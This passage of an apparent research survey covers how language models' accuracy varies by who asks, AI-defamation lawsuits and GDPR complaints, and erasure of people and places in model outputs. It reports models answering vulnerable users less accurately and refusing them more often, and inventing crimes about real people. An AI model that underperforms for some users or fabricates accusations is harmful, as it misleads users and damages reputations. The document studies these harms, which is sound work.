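Other studies test whether accuracy depends on who is asking, rather than on whom the question is about. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question. On a test of common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were all less accurate for users with less education and for non-native speakers of English. Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when the prompt had no biography. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, found that Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on the same test varied by up to 3.8% across 18 stated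 identities, including religions, races and genders. The model's internal signals distinguished true answers from false ones almost equally well for every identity, which suggests that the user's identity affected the model's answers more than its stored knowledge.

### Groups without a measured rate

None of these studies gives a rate of false claims about Indigenous peoples, religious or caste minorities, disabled people or transgender people. The results for women and for East Asian surnames can't be used to estimate those rates, though other researchers may have measured them.

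Part of the difficulty is identifying who belongs to each group. Software can guess gender from many first names, with the errors described above, but it can't tell from a name whether someone is disabled or transgender. Surnames indicate religion or caste only in some cases. Rhue and colleagues sorted people only into men and women, and Ripoll and colleagues note that most research on Wikidata's gender gap does the same. Such studies can't determine whether the gap extends to other gender identities.

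The argument from documentation may apply to many of these groups, but its first premise needs separate evidence for each one. Some groups may also face errors that have little to do with rarity. Ripoll and colleagues cite research showing that Wikidata labels a high proportion of Jewish people as economists or entrepreneurs. A model that has learned this pattern could use it to guess a person's occupation when it doesn't know the real one. The resulting errors would all fit a stereotype, but an error rate would not distinguish them from random mistakes.

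Models may make a different kind of error about transgender people. If someone changed her name after a long public career, most of the training text about her may use her old name, and a model may give that as her current name. A test that counts only claims with no support in the training text would miss this error, and more text about her earlier career could make the error more likely.

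## False accusations against real people, and defamation law

Language models have produced false claims that real people committed embezzlement, sexual assault or murder. Defamation law lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputations, and several people and companies have sued AI developers. Courts have decided few of these cases, and most rulings so far concern only whether a case may go forward.

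### What a plaintiff has to prove

In the United States, defamation is mainly a matter of state law. The wording varies, but a plaintiff generally has to prove four things:

- The defendant made a false statement of fact about the plaintiff, of a kind that damages a reputation.
- The defendant published it, which in law means communicating it to at least one other person.
- The defendant was at fault.
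- The statement caused harm.

The degree of fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who the plaintiff is. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later decisions, public officials and public figures must prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, not that the defendant acted out of spite. They must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases usually require. Private people usually have to prove only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Someone who is prominent in a single public controversy is a "limited-purpose public figure" and must prove actual malice for statements about that controversy.

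The Supreme Court explained in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) why defamation law treats public figures and private people differently. Public figures can usually reach an audience to correct a falsehood, and most of them chose public life and its risks. Private people lack that audience and did not choose those risks, so the law already treats them as more vulnerable to false statements.

Many states presume harm from certain accusations, such as that someone committed a serious crime, under a doctrine called defamation per se. But when the statement concerns a matter of public interest, even a private plaintiff must prove actual malice to get presumed or punitive damages.

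AI companies might also try to rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. The law professor Eugene Volokh argues in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) that the law does not cover text generated by AI.

| Case | False claim at issue | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* (Georgia) | A radio host stood accused of embezzlement | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
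| *Starbuck v. Google* (Delaware) | An activist had committed sexual assault and other crimes | Judge refused to dismiss the case, July 24, 2026 |
| *Keene v. Google* (federal court, Illinois) | An author was serving a life sentence for three murders | Judge let most of the case proceed, September 14, 2026; Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14 |
| *Wolf River Electric v. Google* (Minnesota) | A solar company had faced a lawsuit from the state's attorney general | Federal judge sent the case back to state court, January 2026 |
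| Two publishers against Google (Munich) | The publishers were known for dubious business practices | Preliminary injunction against Google, May 28, 2026; Google said it would appeal |

### Whether readers take the answer as fact

*Walters* is the only one of the American cases that a court has decided on the evidence. Mark Walters hosts nationally syndicated radio programs about gun rights. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, and it falsely replied that Walters had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) describes three independent reasons why the claim failed: the answer did not communicate a fact, OpenAI was not at fault, and Walters had suffered no harm.

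The court's first reason was that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the answer as fact. This reasoning depended heavily on who the reader was. The journalist sat on the foundation's board, had seen ChatGPT invent things before, had seen OpenAI's repeated warnings about errors, and knew that the version he was using predated the lawsuit. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, he testified that he did not believe the answer at first and confirmed within 90 minutes that it was false.

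A landlord who asks a chatbot about a prospective tenant has none of that background, so the same reasoning might not protect a developer in that case. The weight given to warnings is more worrying for victims. Goldman points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that lawsuits of this kind have no future if general disclaimers are enough to defeat liability. But a disclaimer that accompanies every answer doesn't help a reader tell false answers from true ones.

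James Keene's case concerns Google search results rather than a chatbot. Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and later won a pardon by helping the FBI gather evidence in prison against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. His memoir became the television series *Black Bird*. According to his complaint, people who searched for "Jimmy Keene net worth" in 2025 saw an AI Overview, the summary above the search results, stating that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. The overview cited his Wikipedia page, which contained no such claim.

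Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes Judge Thomas Durkin's ruling. Google argued that its summaries carry a disclaimer and that users could check the linked page. Durkin replied that he could not yet resolve the parties' dispute over whether a disclaimer had appeared. He also reasoned that someone typing a basic search wants facts, and that a citation makes further research seem unnecessary. He allowed Keene to proceed over three of the four summaries, excluding one that described Keene as a convicted drug trafficker. That summary was much closer to the truth, although a court had since expunged the conviction.

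The Munich court reached a similar conclusion about citations. When users searched for the publisher Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary GeraMond with the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, they received a summary saying that the company was known for dubious practices. *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results* explains that the system had confused the publishers with other companies suspected of fraud. Connor reported for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle that the judges treated the summary as a self-contained statement and rejected Google's argument that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly.

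PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* describes that ruling as the first German decision to hold Google directly responsible for the content of an AI Overview, rather than treating the overview as a list of other people's pages. The court ordered Google to stop repeating the claims and to pay 80% of the legal costs. The ruling is not final, and as a preliminary injunction it awards no damages.

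### Whether anyone else saw it

A statement may not be defamation unless it was published, which means that someone other than the person accused received it. Publication is easy to prove for a newspaper article, because every reader sees the same words. A chatbot generates a separate answer for each user, and the answer may differ each time. Someone who asks a chatbot about himself and reads an accusation learns that the model can produce it, but not whether anyone else has seen it.

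The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over 22 statements that its AI tools produced between August and October 2025. They included allegations of sexual assault, a criminal record and mistreatment of an ex-wife who does not exist. Google has not argued that any of them are true. Starbuck alleges that his children and colleagues received such statements and that two other people approached him about them. He also alleges that Google's AI generated a response stating that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users.

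Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, found these allegations sufficient for now. Delaware law requires only that a plaintiff could conceivably prove the claim, so the judge had to assume that the AI might have reported its audience correctly. The AI's audience figure is very weak evidence, because language models don't normally have access to records of other users' conversations and might make up a suspiciously exact number when asked. The two people who approached Starbuck matter more, but his lawyer acknowledged that identifying them could be a problem later in the case.

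Google presumably has records that could show who saw what. A plaintiff can demand them only in discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, and a case usually gets that far only if it survives a motion to dismiss. The early rulings are therefore important even though they don't decide who is right. Without the records, publication is particularly hard to prove for someone few people ask about, because they may never hear about the accusation from an acquaintance.

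Shared names also make defamation harder to prove, because the statement has to be about the plaintiff. If a chatbot merges a teacher with a convicted fraudster of the same name, the developer could argue that the conviction is real and belongs to the other man. The teacher would have to show that readers understood the answer to be about him.

### Whether the company was at fault

A language model has no state of mind that a court can examine, so the court looks at what people at the company knew and did. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would make mistakes. The court rejected this argument because it would make a developer liable for every error, no matter how careful the developer had been. Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable developer would have done and how OpenAI fell short of that, but he offered none.

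Walters also failed to prove actual malice. The court treated him as a public figure, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce false answers were industry-leading, and Walters did not dispute that testimony. Goldman sees a problem with using industry practice as the standard, because a company as large as OpenAI effectively sets that standard.

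Some leading models now decline most of the questions they can't answer correctly. In a new negligence case, a plaintiff could argue that a developer whose model still guesses about private people has ignored an available precaution. No court in the existing cases has ruled on that argument, and making it would probably take expert witnesses. Private plaintiffs would still have to pay for that evidence, so the lower standard for them is less of an advantage than it appears.

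A plaintiff may also be able to prove fault by showing that the company was warned about a falsehood. Starbuck complained publicly in December 2023 about false claims by Bard, the forerunner of Google's Gemini, and again in February 2024. His lawsuit also relies on letters that reached Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025, just before the first of the 22 statements. If the right people at Google knew that specific claims were false and did nothing, that could amount to actual malice.

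Volokh takes much the same view in Reason (2025). He thinks Google could be liable if, as Starbuck alleges, it carried on after its executives and lawyers knew about the falsehoods. But he rejects Starbuck's use of an "admission" by Google's AI that it was deliberately biased against people whose politics Google executives dislike, arguing that a chatbot's account of its developer's motives isn't evidence of them.

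Adams also allowed that theory to proceed, while calling it sensational. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, also identifies it as the unusual feature of the case. The judge avoided deciding the new questions that AI raises (Claims Journal, 2026), and the ruling did not find that the AI understood its own design. Google had agreed to assume, for this motion only, that an AI's output can be defamatory. Starbuck will eventually have to prove that the individuals at Google responsible for the statements acted with actual malice.

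Keene's case may test notice more clearly. He complained to Google three times in 2025, and he alleges that the company apologized each time and blamed an AI error. His amended complaint, described in Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), lists further statements from June to September 2026. One repeated that he was serving life without parole, and another called him a former drug kingpin. Google had not responded to the new complaint by mid-October. Keene counts as a limited-purpose public figure, so he has to prove actual malice.

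The later statements show why a complaint may not solve the problem. A newspaper can delete a false sentence, but after a developer blocks one false answer, its system may produce a related one in different words. It is unclear whether a company that knows about the first falsehood also knows that the second is false before the system has written it. Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how Google could have fixed the problem. Adams found no rule requiring Starbuck to do so at this stage, but the question will probably come up again when the parties present evidence.

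### Whether the statement did harm

Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages, which alone was enough to defeat his claim. Starbuck relies mainly on emotional distress. He says that he has feared attacks on his family and that police arrested someone for threatening to kill him. Google argued that Tennessee law, which does not presume damages, should apply. Adams found the alleged distress sufficient under that law too.

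Wolf River Electric has the most concrete evidence of financial loss. The Minnesota solar contractor noticed canceled contracts in late 2024. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers said Google searches had led them to believe the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued it. The company alleges that none of the pages Google cited reported such a lawsuit. Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* reports that four company officers, whom AI Overviews had also named, joined the company's lawsuit against Google as plaintiffs.

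The customers' accounts help prove both publication and harm. The company, a local contractor, will need to prove only negligence if the court treats it as a private plaintiff. But a dispute over which court should hear the case took up most of its first year. *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the company had sent Google a letter claiming more than $24 million in damages. The federal judge ruled that this letter had alerted Google that the case qualified for federal court, and that Google had waited too long to move it there.

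As of October 2025, no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. But Meta, whose AI had falsely linked Starbuck to the January 6 riot at the US Capitol, settled with him in August 2025 and hired him as an adviser on political bias, an offer few private people could expect.

### The European right to accurate data

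People in the European Union and Norway can also use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Anyone can complain to a national data protection authority for free, without having to prove that a third party read the false statement, that the company was negligent or that they lost money as a result. The law protects only living people, so companies such as the Munich publishers can't use it for claims about themselves.

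In 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025 the privacy organization noyb complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority. It asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order the company to delete the defamatory output and adjust its model.

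By then OpenAI had updated ChatGPT to search the web for information about people, and it no longer called Holmen a murderer. Noyb argued that this was not enough, because the false association might remain in the model even if users no longer saw it. The authority had not announced a decision by mid-2025, and the complaint's later status is uncertain. Holmen is known to have gained only the corrected answer, which came from a general change to the product.

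A right to correction is also hard to apply to a language model. A company can edit a wrong birth date in a customer database, but the same billions of parameters produce a model's false answers and its true ones. The developer can filter a name, retrain the model or have it consult current documents. Regulators have disagreed over whether the parameters contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that they do not, while the European Data Protection Board concluded later that year that it depends on the model. The answer affects whether a developer can just hide a false statement or must remove its source.

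If a developer filters a name out of its chatbot's answers, it may also block true statements about everyone who shares that name. An authority can order a correction and fine a company, but a victim who wants compensation normally has to go to court, where harm and money matter again.

### Whether obscure people are hurt more

A false accusation is harder to disprove when little else has been written about the person. The journalist in *Walters* could compare ChatGPT's summary with the real lawsuit, and anyone who doubted the claims about Keene could open his Wikipedia page. A reader who looked up Holmen would have found no biography that contradicted the story. The absence of news reports about such a shocking crime should have raised doubts, but the correct details about his family made the answer more believable. An invented fraud conviction would be even harder to rule out, because newspapers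 don't report every fraud case.

Obscure people are also less able to get a company's attention. When Starbuck posted his complaint in December 2023, he tagged Google's chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. This didn't stop the false statements, but most people would not get even that response. Lawsuits are expensive. Goldman counted at least six lawyers from three firms on OpenAI's side in *Walters*, a case he considered very weak.

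On the other hand, an accusation can't hurt anyone's reputation until somebody asks the question that produces it. In the earlier example of a senator and a shopkeeper, a model made 1,500 false statements a month about the senator and four about the shopkeeper. For the shopkeeper to suffer as much in total, each false statement about her would have to do 375 times as much damage. That is possible if the person asking is deciding whether to lend her money, but most of the four will be trivial errors. Models also often decline to answer questions about names they don't recognize, which protects some of the least known people entirely.

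Prominent people face dangers that private people rarely do. Starbuck's complaint describes death threats, and a false accusation against a political figure can reach strangers who already hate him. Keene's public story also seems to have been the source of the error about him. A life sentence fits Hall, the man Keene informed on, much better than it fits Keene, so the system may have confused two people in the same article. This mistake is less likely to happen to someone whose name doesn't appear in writing about crime, unless they share a name with a criminal.

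The arguments on each side are partly about different quantities. A false accusation probably does more damage, on average, to an obscure person, because readers can't check it and the victim can't answer it. A famous person probably faces more false accusations in total. Neither point settles which group suffers more overall, because obscure people vastly outnumber famous ones. If a million people each faced the shopkeeper's four false statements a month, that would be four million statements a month, and even if only a small share were serious accusations, they would have many victims.

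### Why lawsuits cannot settle the question

In three of the four American cases, the plaintiff already had a public profile, as a radio host, an activist or the subject of a television series. These cases are weak evidence that models mainly defame well-known people, because a false accusation becomes a lawsuit only if the victim finds out about it, can show that someone else saw it and can afford a lawyer. Fame and money help at each step, so prominent people would be overrepresented in court records even if most victims were obscure.

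Court records are a poor guide to how many people models falsely accuse, because the number of lawsuits also depends on the share of victims who sue. In one hypothetical scenario, models falsely accuse 100 public figures and 10,000 private people of crimes, and 5% of the public figures and 0.01% of the private people sue. In another, models falsely accuse 100 people in each group, and 5% of the public figures and 1% of the private people sue. Both scenarios produce five lawsuits from public figures and one from a private person, although the first has 100 times as many private victims.

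There are also very few real cases. By mid-2026 Volokh had counted nine suits of this kind in US courts, according to Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, and the two newest alleged that an AI had mischaracterized real information rather than invented it. Settlements such as Meta's show little about how many people saw a claim. A company that has lost contracts, like Wolf River, has a financial reason to sue that an individual who lost a friend or a job interview may lack. Holmen's complaint suggests that less prominent victims come forward when procedures are cheaper, but one case can't show how many such victims there are.

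A better estimate would start with people chosen at random from several groups, sorted by how well documented they are, instead of with people who complained. Researchers could ask several models the questions that landlords, employers and acquaintances typically ask, and count how often the answers contain a serious false accusation. The developers of Apertus, an open Swiss language model, have used their own defamation test. To estimate the number of victims, researchers would also need to know how often users ask about people in each group, and only the companies that run the chatbots have those records.

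## Erasure: people and places that models leave out or replace

Erasure occurs when a model leaves a person or place out of an answer that should have included it. This is roughly the opposite of a false accusation, which attaches a person's name to something that never happened. A model asked about important African architects may name only the three most famous, or credit one of them with a lesser-known architect's building. Much erasure involves no false statement, so a test that counts confabulations can't detect it.

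### Omission, replacement and misattribution

Erasure takes three forms:

- Omission: the model never names the person or place.
- Replacement: the model names a better-known person or place instead.
- Misattribution: the model credits the person's work to somebody else.

Crediting a famous architect with a building someone else designed is a confabulation. Omitting a person or place is a confabulation only if the answer also claims to be complete. Whether a replacement is false depends on the question. "Paris" is not a false answer to a request for a city to visit, but a list of early-career physicists that includes a professor near retirement contains an error. Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, found errors of this kind when they asked six open models to recommend physicists. Accuracy dropped when the request specified a career stage, and the models consistently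 favored senior scholars.

Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, propose defining erasure by comparing a model's output with a better alternative. The output erases something if the alternative gives it more emphasis and does less to repeat a social or historical pattern that ought not to continue. Leaving someone out can't be enough on its own, since every list of ten names leaves out nearly everyone. Both the output and the alternative must reflect the information that the task calls for, so a summary can't erase a fact that was never in the article. In the paper's example, a model's news summary states that a man "died in an officer-involved shooting." The alternative states that police officers shot and killed him, which makes clear who fired.

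Liu and colleagues reviewed nine earlier papers on erasure by language systems and found that few said what the systems should produce instead. This matters for measurement because a researcher who compares a model's list of physicists with all physicists may reach a different conclusion from one who compares it with famous physicists.

### How declining to answer can increase omission

Suppose we ask two models who designed each of 100 little-known bridges. One always gives a name, and the other declines to answer when its confidence is low.

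| | Always answers | Declines when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Names the right engineer | 40 | 25 |
| Names the wrong engineer | 60 | 5 |
| Declines | 0 | 70 |

The first model attributes a bridge to the wrong engineer on 60% of questions, and the cautious model does so on 5%. But the cautious model also credits 15 fewer engineers for their own work. Its refusals at least show the user that something is missing, whereas a list of ten recommended engineers doesn't show who was left out.

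The references that models supply show signs of the same trade-off. Naser found that the real papers cited by ten models had median citation counts between 359 and 1,132, while the medians for the papers' fields were between 50 and 100. The two models with the lowest medians also invented references most often. One explanation is that a model invents fewer references when it keeps to famous papers, but it then leaves out more of the obscure ones. But Naser's method exaggerates the preference for famous work, because if a model tries to cite an obscure paper and garbles the details, the reference counts as fabricated and is left out of the median.

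A model can also decline to answer and then guess anyway. *Remembering Unequally* (2025), a study of whether models can list researchers' coauthors, reproduces a reply in which the model recommended checking a database, then offered five names from a "hypothetical search." The warning means this isn't strictly a confabulation, but the real coauthors are still missing.

### The first formal measure of geographical erasure

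Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023), in *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, compared how readily a model mentions a country with how many English speakers live there. They gave models the beginning of a sentence, such as "I live in", and recorded the probability of each of 127 countries as the continuation. They then rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1. For each country *i*,

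- *p*ᵢ is the country's share of the model's predictions.
- *t*ᵢ is its share of all English speakers in the 127 countries.

The model erases the country if *t*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ is greater than 3, meaning that it underpredicts the country by more than a factor of three. The overall score adds up the erased countries:

erasure = Σ *t*ᵢ × ln(*t*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

For instance, a country with 6% of English speakers and 1% of the predictions has a ratio of 6 and adds 0.06 × ln 6, or about 0.11. A country with 0.06% of the speakers and 0.01% of the predictions has the same ratio but adds only 0.001. The formula gives more weight to erasure that affects more people.

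Schwöbel and colleagues chose the threshold of 3 for mathematical convenience, because it brings the score close to a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. They note that an American guideline on discrimination in hiring would imply a threshold of 1.25, which could add countries to the list of erased countries but not remove any.

They tested four sizes of GPT-2, three of GPT-Neo, two of OpenLLaMA, and GPT-NeoX, using 955 wordings of the sentence. Twenty-two countries were erased by at least one model, and all ten models erased Eswatini, Madagascar, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda. GPT-2 gave "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. Larger models did little better than smaller ones.

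The predictions closely followed the training text. GPT-NeoX was trained on the Pile, so the team could count how often its training text mentioned each country. The model's erasure score was 0.46 when its predictions were compared with countries' English-speaking populations, but only 0.08 when they were compared with those counts. A model that reproduced the Pile's country frequencies exactly would also have scored 0.46 against the population figures. This is a correlation, and the team does not claim to have proved that the training text caused the erasure.

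Liu and colleagues see no clear reason why a model's probabilities should match population rather than, for example, where its users live. It is also unclear whether the score measures the erasure of Pakistan or of English speakers in Pakistan. Models split some country names into several tokens, which tends to lower the probability of those names. The ten models were base models, so the results don't show how often a current chatbot would mention Uganda in response to a user's request.

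Further training nearly eliminated the erasure in the smallest GPT-2 model when the test sentences resembled the training ones, and it only slightly reduced the model's general ability to predict text. But this training made the model mention Uganda more often without teaching it anything about the country. In a chatbot, the same remedy could lead to made-up claims about places the chatbot would otherwise have left out.

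### Later measurements of missing places

Travel recommendations are closer to ordinary use. In *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025) collected 280 replies from Google's PaLM 2, a 2023 model, to prompts such as "I like art. Which city should I visit?" Eight of 22 world regions never appeared in the replies. Four of these, the Caribbean, Melanesia, Micronesia and Polynesia, have few large cities, so their absence is not very surprising. Eastern and Western Africa were also missing, which is harder to explain by size because each has hundreds of millions of people.

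The model also left out nearly all the cities in some regions that it mentioned often. London was the only city it recommended in Northern Europe, and Paris accounted for 94% of the mentions of Western Europe.

Qadri and colleagues also describe erasure by simplification, in which a model mentions a place but reduces it to one theme. They had people label the themes in 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities written by an older model, PaLM. Nine of the ten cities whose descriptions mentioned culture least often were in Africa or Asia. A description of Lagos that covers only trade may be accurate, so an error rate would not reflect this problem.

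Later studies found similar gaps, though mostly in small models. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) tested the university recommendations of three models. Llama 3.1 8B covered 48% of countries and a Gemma model covered 17%. India scored zero with all three models, despite its very large university system. *Web search in Latin America* cites a study in which models had to name a country from information about it, and they were less accurate for countries in the Global South.

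### Why studies of recommended scholars disagree

Barolo and colleagues asked their six models to recommend physicists several times a day for about a month, and compared the names with everyone who had published in American Physical Society journals. The models overrepresented men and scholars with names that software classified as White, and underrepresented Asian scholars. Scholars based in the United States made up 30% of the journals' authors but more than half of the recommendations on every task.

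Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Recommended?*, reached a different conclusion. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the Chinese model GLM-4 for 50 important scholars in each of four areas of artificial intelligence. The models' lists did not differ significantly from the researchers' own lists by gender, race or country. The models' lists included slightly more scholars from developing countries, though that difference could be due to chance.

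The results differ largely because the teams used different comparison groups. Barolo and colleagues used all published authors, while Tian and colleagues used 50 eminent scholars per area, whom they selected by citations and their own judgment. Suppose women make up 20% of a field's authors and 8% of its 50 most eminent scholars, and a model's list is 10% women. Women's share of the list is half their share of the whole field, but slightly higher than their share of the eminent group. Both results are correct, since models can reproduce an existing imbalance among famous scholars without adding to it.

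Tian and colleagues' comparison also had little power to detect a difference. If 20% of the names on a reference list of 50 belonged to one group, that group would have to make up about 38% of a model's list of 50 for a standard test to find the difference significant. Combining the four areas would lower that threshold to about 29%, which is still a large change. The two studies also covered different fields and models.

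### When the model chooses from a supplied list

When a model makes recommendations from memory, a skew could come from which names it has learned or from how it treats them. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) isolated the second cause by giving models a list of papers to choose from. The study took 660 recent articles from 22 fields, gave each article's real references invented authors with clearly male or clearly female names, and asked four models to select the most relevant references. The same paper appeared under both male and female names, so its quality could not explain a difference in how often each version was selected.

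The differences were small. GPT-4o chose papers with male names when men were the minority on the list roughly 9% more often than it chose papers with female names when women were the minority. Claude Sonnet favored whichever gender was in the majority, by roughly 4%. None of the models showed a significant difference when the list was evenly split, though a fixed preference for men in GPT-4o would be expected to appear there too. Telling the models to treat authors neutrally helped only modestly. The names were all English, so the experiment provides no evidence about ethnicity.

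Models can also favor a narrow set of papers even when the listed authors are false. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, gave eleven models from three companies random panels of 30 papers, with real titles and abstracts but false authors and dates. The models could choose up to ten papers from each panel. All eleven strongly favored a small subset, and their preferences overlapped, so switching to another company's model would not solve the problem. But the study compared the models' choices with random choice, and some of the favored papers may have been better. The models may also have recognized famous papers by their titles.

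These experiments suggest that a person's name has only a small effect once a model has been given the paper. Being left off the list is probably a bigger problem for little-known scholars.

### Asking for a more diverse list

Asking for a more diverse list may reduce omissions but make the list less accurate. *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Espín-Noboa and Méndez, 2026), a sequel to the physics study with 22 models, found that factual accuracy fell when users requested only women or a balance of women and men, but stayed high when they requested only men. This is what we would expect if rarity leads to false claims, because a model that has learned about fewer female physicists runs out of real ones sooner and starts inventing them.

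Web search improved the general quality of the lists from Google's Gemini models but made their gender balance worse. Search helps a model confirm that a physicist exists, but the pages it finds may still be skewed toward people who are already prominent.

The location in a prompt also affects the lists of scholars that models produce. *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) extended the series to 43 models and varied the language, location and role given in the prompt. According to Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, prompts set in South Africa produced less factual lists, while prompts set in Japan produced accurate but homogeneous lists, dominated by highly productive scholars. The Japanese lists would score well on a test that measured only false names.

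### Machine-written text in small Wikipedias

Erasure might also worsen over time. People use models to write about small languages and minority subjects, some of that text ends up on Wikipedia, and developers train later models on it. If the text is wrong or leaves things out, the later models learn less about these subjects, and people publish those models' output too.

MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* reported in September 2025 that volunteers working on four African languages estimated that 40 to 60% of the articles in their Wikipedia editions were uncorrected machine translations. For Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, the magazine estimated that more than two thirds of Wikipedia pages longer than several sentences were at least partly machine-translated.

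The Greenlandic Wikipedia is an extreme case. Its administrator, Kenneth Wehr, found that people who didn't speak Greenlandic had written almost all of its articles, some using machine translation. He deleted most of the articles and later asked for the site to be closed, and Wikipedia's language committee agreed in 2025. Closing the site prevents new errors there but leaves less Greenlandic text online.

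Small languages are especially exposed to bad Wikipedia articles because Wikipedia can make up much of their digital text. If it supplied 60% of a language's training text and half of that was machine-translated, 30% of the training text would be machine-translated. The same number of bad articles would have little effect in English, which has far more text.

None of this measures the effect on later models. Developers may filter out poor translations, and even clumsy text may teach a model some useful vocabulary. To find out, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one with the machine-translated articles and one without, and have fluent speakers compare the results.

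### Whether knowledge is narrowing

The prediction that repeated training on machine-written text destroys rare knowledge comes mainly from models of the process. Suppose one in 1,000 documents mentions a particular poet, and a language model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 new documents. The chance that none of them mentions her is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, a model trained only on those documents can't learn about her. If ten in every 1,000 documents mentioned her, at least one of the new documents would almost certainly mention her too.

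This is the worst case, because real developers also train on text written by people. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) warns that even a group of models trained on their collective output can eventually degenerate, but argues that diversity among the models reduces the risk. That protection depends on the models actually being different. Alemohammad and colleagues' eleven models made overlapping choices, which suggests that using several companies' products may add less variety than it appears.

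*What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) found that the variety of claims models made about the world was generally increasing over time, and that retrieval increased it further. But on topics specific to a country, the models' answers from memory reflected English-language knowledge more than knowledge in the local language.

By contrast, *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) found that leading models often gave the same few standard answers to questions with many valid ones. Both findings can be true, because models can become more varied and still give only a small share of the valid answers. For example, a new model might name six poets where its predecessor named four, when 200 would be valid answers. Neither study measured whether people who rely on models now know about fewer things.

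### Whether erasure is an epistemic injustice

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes a wrong done to people specifically in their capacity as knowers. She distinguishes two kinds:

- Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice about a speaker's social identity leads a hearer to give the speaker less credibility than they deserve. An example is a jury that disbelieves a defendant because he is Black.
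- Hermeneutical injustice occurs when a group's exclusion from shaping shared concepts leaves its members unable to understand or explain an important part of their experience. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, women who suffered it struggled to describe what had happened to them.

Neither kind of injustice requires anyone to intend harm. A hearer can be prejudiced without realizing it, and hermeneutical injustice has no individual culprit. So a language model's lack of malice doesn't settle whether its omissions are unjust.

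Testimonial injustice requires prejudice, though, and Fricker excludes innocent mistakes about someone's credibility. A model that omits a physicist because it learned almost nothing about her has not judged her less credible. Obscurity isn't a social identity either, and models also omit obscure men. He's experiment comes closer to testimonial injustice, because GPT-4o sometimes rated the same paper as less relevant when its authors had female names. But the effect was small, and it is doubtful that a model can be a prejudiced hearer in Fricker's sense.

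Hermeneutical injustice covers fewer cases than "erasure" suggests. A missing biography does not deprive anyone of the concepts they need to understand their own life. But a model might repeatedly explain an illness, a kinship system or a land dispute in outsiders' terms and never in the community's own. If enough people came to rely on such answers, the community's concepts could become harder to communicate. Mollema (2025) calls this "generative hermeneutical erasure." Liu and colleagues, who cite Mollema, note that it is hard to specify what a model should reply instead to a question such as "What gives life to the body?"

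Fricker separates both kinds of epistemic injustice from the unfair distribution of goods such as information and education. Most of the omissions measured so far fit better under unfair distribution, because the missing scholars and cities lose a share of attention. People may still have committed an epistemic injustice before the model was trained. If colleagues dismissed a scientist's work because she was a woman, and so wrote little about it, a model trained on their writing will reproduce the effect of their prejudice without being prejudiced itself.

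## Whether tests include the people and languages most affected

A test can detect errors only about the people its questions cover and only in the languages it uses. The right share of questions for each group depends on whether the test is meant to represent the world's people, the questions that users ask, or the cases in which a false answer does the most harm.

Suppose 8% of a test's questions are about people in one region. With invented figures for each target, the comparison might look like this:

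| Target | Region's share of the target | Test's share divided by target's share |
|---|---|---|
| The world's people | 16% | 0.5 |
| Questions that users ask | 4% | 2 |
| Serious false accusations | 40% | 0.2 |

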